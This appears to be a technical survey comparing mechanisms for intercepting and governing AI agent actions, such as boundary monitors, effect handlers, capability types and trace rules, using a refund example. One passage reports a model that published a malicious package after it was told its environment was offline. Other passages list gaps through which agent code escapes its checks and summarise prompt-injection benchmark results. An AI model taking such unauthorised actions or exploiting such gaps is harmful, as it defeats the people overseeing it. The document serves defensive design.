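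The agent usually continues while the oracle decides. The monitor applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can read. It holds back a deferred web request that would change something, such as a refund, and gives the agent a stand-in reply. A request that only fetches data has to wait, because the agent needs the real answer. If the agent next tries to send the e-mail about the refund, KAIROS first settles the held refund, so the customer doesn't read about a payment that the oracle then refuses.

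The monitor can discard the held request and the copied files, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's conversation. It sends the agent a notice that the refund did not happen and relies on the model to account for this. An effect handler whose resumptions can run more than once could avoid leaving the stand-in reply behind. It could run the rest of the program with a provisional receipt while holding back every effect. If the refund is refused, it could discard that run and resume again from the refund with the refusal as the answer.

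Coverage at the boundary costs meaning. For one refund, the two kinds of check might receive the following:

| Framework hook | Monitor at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Tool `refund`, order A17, amount 40 dollars | Outgoing POST request to the payment provider, with a body that contains `A17` and `4000` |

The proxy decrypts the request, so the number is visible. But the monitor has no general way to determine that the number is an amount in cents, or that requests to this address issue refunds while requests to another address at the same provider only look them up. A firewall that doesn't decrypt traffic would detect only the destination and the volume of data.

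Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this as a semantic gap. Their policies can refer to paths, destinations and values, so they can express only some of the rules that a tool-level policy can. The oracle has to decide the rest from the task and the record of earlier events. A hook can enforce a refund limit of 100 dollars with one comparison that always gives the same result, whereas a language model that reads a web request may misjudge it.

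Matching values has a similar weakness. KAIROS treats a value as trusted if it equals one from a trusted source, ignoring case and spaces. If the policy requires a trusted amount and the task specifies 40 dollars, a request for 4000 cents doesn't match, so an ordinary refund goes to the oracle.

The published results are good, but they don't measure this loss. The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether planted text can make an agent act against its user. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, against 82.7% without protection. With a variant that refused everything the policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7%. However, AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there were no real files or connections to monitor. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each named tool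 call into an event, and their policy specified which argument of each tool contains the destination. The tests therefore kept much of the meaning that a real boundary would lose. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they call for a benchmark with real system effects.

Deferral also made longer tasks less reliable. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack with KAIROS, compared with a published figure of 55.5% for the unprotected agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The monitor itself added only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request.

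### Code analysis with a sandbox for each call

Adam and colleagues take a middle course by checking a tool's effects inside the tool, where they still have names such as "write a file". Their method starts with an analysis of the source code. For the `write_file` tool with hidden metrics, the analyser produces a summary along these lines:

```
path    -> may affect a file write
content -> may affect a file write
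content -> may affect a network write
```

The summary works much like an effect row, except that software infers it from existing code. Neither includes the arguments of a particular call. If the user's policy permits writes only in the workspace, the client has to reject the tool, because the summary can't guarantee that `path` will be inside it.

The tool's developer can fix this by replacing the plain file write with a sandboxed version. The client sends a policy with each call, and the sandbox checks the actual path against that policy just before writing. Before the client calls the tool, a second analysis checks that every effect happens inside a sandbox and that the tool's code can't alter the policy before it reaches the sandbox. In the `write_file` example, the metrics request still has no sandbox, so the client rejects the tool whenever the user is working on confidential code.

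Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three tasks for a coding agent. Each task had a version that did only what the user intended and a version with an unwanted effect, such as publishing an API key on GitHub. They replayed recorded sessions, so differences in a model's choices couldn't change the results.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
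| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six replayed sessions on one tool server, with correct policies supplied in advance, show that the method can work but not how often it would. It also requires the tool's developer to add the sandboxes, the client to support them, and a remote server to prove that it is running the code the analyser examined. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python and JavaScript, for which Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections.

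The analysis also doesn't cover shell commands, databases or web services. For a shell command, the prototype makes all file writes temporary, checks them when the program exits, and limits network access to permitted domains. It could block the month-end program from reaching the payment provider, but it couldn't allow two refunds and refuse the other ten, because all twelve go to the same domain.

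The boundary doesn't have to recognise a refund if another check does. Hempel and colleagues describe checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary as complementary. In Tallam's design, each decision is made once, with the full context, and then enforced by controls on the network, identities, machines and data. A modest version of this is already practical for refunds. The gateway holds the payment credential and applies the 100-dollar limit, and a network rule blocks every other connection from the agent's machine to the payment provider. The network rule needs only the destination, which is available at the boundary, while the gateway has the amount it needs to apply the limit. The month-end program would then fail at its first refund unless it called the gateway, where the budget would apply to each payment.

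## Agent programs written with language-level handlers

The month-end program pays each refund through an ordinary function call, so a hook on the shell tool can't intercept individual refunds. A developer can instead write an agent program in which every payment, e-mail and model call is an operation, and wrap the program in effect handlers. Python libraries supply handlers but can't stop a program from bypassing them. Languages with effect rows check which operations a function may request, and ETAS, the language by Tan, Wang and colleagues, also checks the order of those operations.

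### Handler stacks in Python

In the Python design that Wang proposes, an operation is an object that a script calls like a function. A handler is a class with a method for each operation it answers. The refund limit would look like this:

```python
class RefundLimit(Handler):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.register(refund, self.limited_refund)

    def limited_refund(self, order_id, amount):
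        if amount > 100:
            return "refused: over the limit"
        return refund(order_id, amount)   # goes to the next handler outward

with LiveServices(), RefundLimit():
    settle("A17")
```

`LiveServices` stands for a handler that performs the real lookups, payments and e-mails. The last handler in the `with` statement receives each request first, whereas in LangChain's middleware list the first wrapper receives it first. A developer who moves checks from one to the other therefore has to reverse their order.

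The method receives no resumption. It returns an answer and the script continues, which makes it a tail-resumptive clause, like tool middleware. Unlike middleware, it also receives refund requests that a helper function makes deep inside a tool. The handler can also act after the rest of the block has finished, because Python then calls its `__exit__` method. A refund handler could keep its receipts and cancel them in `__exit__` if the block ended in an exception.

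The main advantage is that a developer can change the handler stack without changing the script. In Wang's first example, a script asks a model for a list of research topics and then for a description of each. One stack sends the description requests to a live model in parallel, which cuts the running time from about 20 seconds to about 5. Another answers every model call from a recorded trace. A refund team could use such a trace to rerun last week's complaints under a new spending limit without paying for model calls. But the trace is only reliable up to the first changed answer. If a refund that was paid last week is refused under the new limit, the next recorded reply will still be the one the model wrote after reading a receipt for that refund.

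The parallel stack's handler returns a future, an object that will contain the answer later, and the script continues at once. That works when the script only passes the future on to another operation. But `settle` tests whether the result is a receipt. Since a future is not a receipt, the script would tell the customer that a colleague will be in touch, even though the payment was going through. To avoid this, the handler for `refund` would have to wait for the real answer, as Wang's handler for the list of topics does.

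On three number puzzles, a search script took 34 to 37 seconds with parallel handlers and 413 to 465 seconds with sequential ones. Wang reports an average speed-up of 10.88 times, but the individual times give speed-ups of 11.2 to 13.4 times. The script is faster because the model calls run in parallel, which a developer could also achieve by rewriting the script, but the handlers make that unnecessary.

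The search script calls Python's `print` directly to display its results. No handler receives that call, so the results are printed under every handler stack, including one meant for testing. An ordinary web request to the payment provider would also bypass the stack, without a Python error or warning.

*effectful*, a Python library from the research organisation Basis, has the same weakness but goes further in connecting handlers to agents. According to Basis' *LLM Interface*, a developer can declare a function and leave its body to a language model. The model's tool calls go through an operation named `tool_call`, so a handler can log them. Other handlers retry failed calls or replay a model's recorded replies.

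A model can call any operation defined in the scope around its function. In one example, a function that writes stories has twelve tools, including a weather lookup and a joke generator left over from earlier examples. If a developer defined `refund` in the same scope, the model writing the stories could issue refunds. Many of the example prompts end with "Do not use any tools", which works only if the model complies.

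*effectful* can also run Python code that a model has written. In the last example from Basis, the model wrote a function that generates a story chapter by chapter, with a loop that catches every exception, prints a message and tries again. If a refund handler raised an exception to stop a function like this, the function would catch it and request the refund again, possibly forever. A handler that holds a resumption can stop the program by dropping the resumption, which generated code cannot catch.

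### Effect rows and the effects outside them

Koka and OCaml 5 both have effect handlers, but only Koka has effect rows, the part of a function's type that lists the effects it may perform. If a developer forgets the handler for `send_email`, Koka's compiler finds the operation in the program's row and rejects the program. OCaml compiles the program, and when `settle` runs, it looks up the order, pays the 40 dollars and then fails with an "unhandled effect" exception. The customer gets the money but no email explaining it.

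Neither language turns every effect into an operation that a handler can intercept. In Koka, printing and network access appear in the effect row, but as built-in effects that a program can't handle the way it handles its own operations. In OCaml, they are plain function calls and don't appear in any type. Both languages can call libraries written in C. Koka's compiler doesn't check the type that a programmer declares for a C function, so one that pays refunds could be declared with an empty effect row.

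A language can close most of this gap by removing the ordinary ways to cause effects. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent code in Scala 3 with a system called TACIT, which uses capabilities in place of effect handlers. A capability is a program value, such as an open file or a network connection, and code can cause the matching effect only if it holds that value. The compiler records in each type which capabilities a value may use. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` may use the file `f`, while one of type `String -> Unit` may use no capabilities. These types are more precise than an effect row, which would list only "write a file" without identifying the file.

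The agent sends Scala code to TACIT as the argument of an MCP tool call. TACIT compiles it in a restricted mode that bans reflection, unchecked type casts and unsafe library functions, including the global `print`. TACIT runs the code only if it compiles, and the code can reach files, processes and the network only through a library of about 1,000 lines. People therefore have to trust the compiler, the library and the runtime, but not the model.

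Tracked capabilities can also prevent a leak that involves only permitted steps. An agent may need to read a customer's card number and send e-mail, but a row that lists both operations also allows it to e-mail the card number. TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can transform the contents only with a function that uses no capabilities, so the function can shorten the card number to four digits but can't send it anywhere.

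Odersky and colleagues tested this with 131 trials per model on a small software project that contained secrets. In most trials they planted malicious instructions in files, and in 11 they asked for the secrets directly or under a false pretext. No secret reached the agent's output with the wrapper, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The team wrote these tasks itself, but TACIT also blocked all but one of the attacks in four domains of the public AgentDojo benchmark.

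Writing typed code did little harm to the models' performance. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The guarantee doesn't cover other programs that the code starts. If the agent may run `python`, the month-end script can pay its twelve refunds without the type system checking them, and the list of permitted commands is the only safeguard. TACIT also can't detect a mistake within the agent's permissions, such as a 40-dollar refund on the wrong order.

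### Checking code that a model writes during the run

A compiler normally checks a program before it starts, but an agent may write code while the program runs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, makes that code part of the program. The developer writes a call such as `agent[Receipt]("refund order A17")`. When the program reaches the call, a model writes Scala code to produce the receipt, and the compiler checks that code as if a developer had typed it at that point in the program.

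Suppose the model's code pays the refund on its first line and returns the text "done" on its second. The expected result is a receipt, so the compiler rejects the code before either line runs and sends the error message to the model for another attempt. In Python, the first line would have paid the 40 dollars before any check caught the wrong result. The protection covers only code that the compiler rejects, so a snippet with the right types can still pay one refund and crash before the next.

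As in *effectful*, the names in scope determine which tools the model can use, but here the compiler enforces this on the generated code. Capture checking extends this enforcement to the effects behind those names. On a benchmark of web research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of snippets, and the agent needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. On 392 customer-service tasks, the agent solved 76.0%, which Zhao and colleagues describe as level with their baseline agent.

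*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proves a general result behind such systems, that whatever the type system guarantees for all ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof uses a small formal language in which an agent call gets a program from a model, and that program may itself contain agent calls, down to a fixed depth. Replacing every agent call with the code the model returned gives an ordinary program that behaves the same way, so the guarantees still apply. For example, if the type system guarantees that a function with no `refund` in its row never requests a refund, that remains true when a model writes the function.

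### A dry run that hides an unapproved payment

Dry runs are easy to get wrong when each tool implements them separately. Tan and colleagues cite a user of the coding agent aider who wanted a patch to review. One option showed the changes but also modified the files, and adding the dry-run option left the user with no patch. They also cite an evaluation in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was told it was working in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to the public Python index.

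In ETAS, a dry run is the same program under a different handler. The example from Tan and colleagues applies a patch to a code repository after a person approves it. The same program for refunds would be:

```
spec ApprovedRefund = Approval.request >> Payments.refund;

flow pay(r: Refund) -> unit
    ![Approval.request, Payments.refund] ~ ApprovedRefund {
  if perform Approval.request(r) {
    perform Payments.refund(r);
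  }
}

let DryRun = handler { Payments.refund(r) => { resume; } };
```

The list after `!` is the effect row. The name after `~` refers to a trace rule, which restricts the order of requests. Here, `>>` means that a request for approval must come before any request for a refund. Under `pay(r) with DryRun`, the program asks the supervisor, and if she agrees, the handler receives the refund request and resumes the program without paying.

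If $\epsilon$ is the row of the program, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of operations that the handler answers and $\epsilon_h$ the operations that the handler performs itself, the row under the handler is

$$(\epsilon \setminus \mathcal{H}) \,\cup\, \epsilon_h.$$

`DryRun` answers refunds and performs nothing, so only `Approval.request` is left. The table compares the correct `pay` with two faulty versions:

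| Version of `pay` | Row | Row under `DryRun` | Requests, in order | Trace rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then refunds if approved | approval, refund | approval | approval, then perhaps refund | Satisfied |
| Refunds without asking | refund | empty | refund | Violated |
| Refunds, then asks | approval, refund | approval | refund, approval | Violated |

A developer who relied on effect rows could test either faulty version in a dry run, find nothing wrong, and remove `DryRun`. The next refund would then go out without approval. Koka and Links have the same limitation, because their rows also drop handled operations and don't record order.

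The request summary that ETAS keeps beside the row is an expression for the possible sequences of requests, and a handler removes nothing from it. With $a$ for an approval request, $r$ for a refund request, $1$ for no request and $\sqcup$ for "either of these", the summary of the correct `pay` and the sequences that the rule allows are

$$A = a\,;(1 \sqcup r) \qquad\qquad P = 1 \,\sqcup\, a\,;(a \sqcup r)^{*}.$$

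`pay` requests approval and then either stops or requests a refund. The rule allows either no requests or an approval request followed by any mix of approval and refund requests. If the handler makes its own requests, ETAS interleaves them with the program's requests.

The compiler compares the two expressions. If every sequence in $A$ satisfies the rule, the compiler has proved the program safe in this respect. If every sequence violates it, the compiler rejects the program. If some do and some don't, for example because one branch asks first and another pays first, the program compiles with a residual monitor, a small state machine that follows the requests while the program runs. For the refund rule it needs three states: nobody has asked yet, someone has asked, and the rule has been violated. Each request reaches the monitor before any handler, so the monitor also catches an early refund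 during a dry run. It then ends the run with an error instead of returning a refusal and letting the program continue.

The rule covers requests for approval but not the supervisor's answers. A program that asks for approval, is refused and issues the refund anyway satisfies it, and so does one that asks once and pays twelve refunds. In the example, the `if` prevents the first mistake. For real payments, Tan and colleagues also require the host, the trusted code that carries out effects, to authorise each request based on its arguments and the history of the run. This serves the same purpose as the gateway's refund limit, so the language doesn't remove the need for such a check.

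ETAS handlers are also more limited than those in Eff. A clause may resume at most once, and only as its last step, so ETAS doesn't allow the `cancel_refund` clause from the middleware comparison or a clause that runs the rest of the program twice.

### How far the ETAS tests go

Tan and colleagues tested programs they had written themselves in ETAS. The largest is a 7,671-line coding agent. They ran its file-reading component through ten scripted scenarios, with handlers supplying the model's and tools' replies. Four scenarios finished, the other six stopped at the intended point, and the recorded requests matched expectations in all ten.

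The compiler was tested on six very small programs. It accepted the two correct ones, one of which was a dry run. It rejected the other four, each of which had a planted fault: a missing approval, a late approval, a forbidden write hidden by a handler, and a write missing from the row. These results are good evidence that the compiler implements the design, but they don't show how often real agent programs break such rules or how much work it takes to move one to ETAS.

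The proofs cover a core version of the language and assume that the host reports every effect it causes. The compiler is more conservative than the formal analysis in the case of the hidden write. It rejects the program, while the analysis could leave the decision to a residual monitor.

Effect information also helps the compiler optimise programs by showing which tools and data fields a workflow uses. On 12 test workflows, removing the unused ones cut the model's input by 67.8%. On 26 others, optimised programs ran 23.2% faster, excluding time spent waiting for models.

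ETAS can also recheck an agent that revises its own code. A developer sets a fixed row and trace rule, and every revision must satisfy both before it runs. An agent that answers financial questions improved from 69.9% to 78.9% correct over five rounds of revision. That gain measures the effect of the revisions, and measuring what the row and trace rule contributed would require a comparison without them.

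### A governance wrapper with machine-checked proofs

Developers might worry that checking every effect will change what a correct program does. McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves that under certain conditions it doesn't. The proofs cover a function $\mathcal{G}$ that takes any handler $h$ and returns a governed one. For a request $d$, which McCann calls a directive, it works as follows:

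$$\mathcal{G}(h)(d) \;=\; \begin{cases} \text{run } h(d),\ \text{record it, return its answer} & \text{if every check passes} \\ \text{loop forever} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The checks cover things such as the program's trust level and permissions. One theorem is that no outside effect happens without a prior check, whatever the program and the handler. Another is that if the checks pass, the program produces the same result as it would without them, apart from the extra log entries. A proof assistant, which verifies each step of a proof mechanically, accepted all 454 theorems.

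The first theorem assumes that a program can affect the world only through directives. A direct call to `print` in Wang's Python scripts, for example, breaks that assumption. The theorem also does not establish that a check makes the right decision. The safety property is weaker than what the wrapper enforces. The wrapper checks each directive separately, but under McCann's definition of the property, permission continues after an effect, so a program that made two payments after one check would satisfy it.

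McCann's second theorem assumes that every check approves its request and that the wrapper never changes a request. It therefore doesn't cover a run in which a check refuses the third of five requests, or one in which a check lowers a 400-dollar refund to 100 dollars.

A refusal leaves the program in an endless loop. If `settle` requested 400 dollars, the support agent would hang and never reach the branch that writes to the customer. This keeps the mathematics simple, since a run that never ends can't return a wrong result. A working system would need to return a refusal, as most verdict hooks do, or set a timeout.

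All of this describes a mathematical model. To connect the model to a running system, McCann compared a verified specification of the interpreter with the deployed runtime on more than 70,000 random sequences of directives and found no disagreement. The test is substantial, but the guarantee for the real system still depends on it and on there being no other routes to the outside.

### Handlers beside the other interception points

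Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub and estimates that 46% of production configurations define the agent's behavior partly in settings files and partly in Python code. Only 54% of the warnings from Liu's error checker were correct when it read just the settings files, compared with 96% to 100% when it also read the Python code. An effect row for the Python part of such an agent would likewise be incomplete, because it would omit tools that the settings files add.

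TACIT avoids part of this problem because it is an MCP server. The agent can be written in any language, and only the code it submits has to be Scala. But the guarantee then covers only what goes through TACIT.

In this comparison, "typed handlers" means handlers in languages such as Koka and ETAS. The first six rows give the answers to the questions from the original refund example, and the last three list practical advantages that handlers inside the program usually lack.

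| | Middleware | Verdict hooks | Interrupts | Gateways | Typed handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions become requests? | Calls to registered tools | Tool calls that the framework's hooks cover | Only what a node passes to `interrupt` | Messages to the servers behind the gateway | Every operation in the handled block, including those inside tool code |
| What can it do with the rest of the run? | Supply one answer or raise an exception | Let it continue or end it | Delay it, drop it, or resume it by replay | Supply one answer while the client waits | Run, store or drop it; ETAS allows only running or dropping |
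| Whom does it cover? | Agents that have it installed | Configured agents, and sub-agents in some frameworks | The node that calls it | Every client that connects through it | Everything the block calls within the program |
| How do several combine? | They nest in list order | A refusal overrides approvals; edits can conflict | Each answer needs a match, by position or identifier | In the order the gateway sets | They nest in the order of the program text |
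| Which checks take place before the run? | Ordinary types only | In Strands, which answers suit an event | Ordinary types only | None on the agent's code | Unhandled operations; in ETAS, also the order of requests |
| What record remains? | Whatever the wrapper logs | The request and verdict, if logged | Saved state and answers | Requests and replies, if logged, outside the agent | Whatever a handler logs; in ETAS, every request in order |
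| Can a paused run survive a restart? | No | In Claude Code, if the hook defers the call | Yes, with a database | Only if the client saves the run | Usually not |
| Can the check use another language? | No | Yes, as a script or web service | Only the approval software | Yes | Usually not |
| Does the check run in a separate process? | No | Yes, as a script or web service | The decision can; the pause can't | Yes | Usually not |
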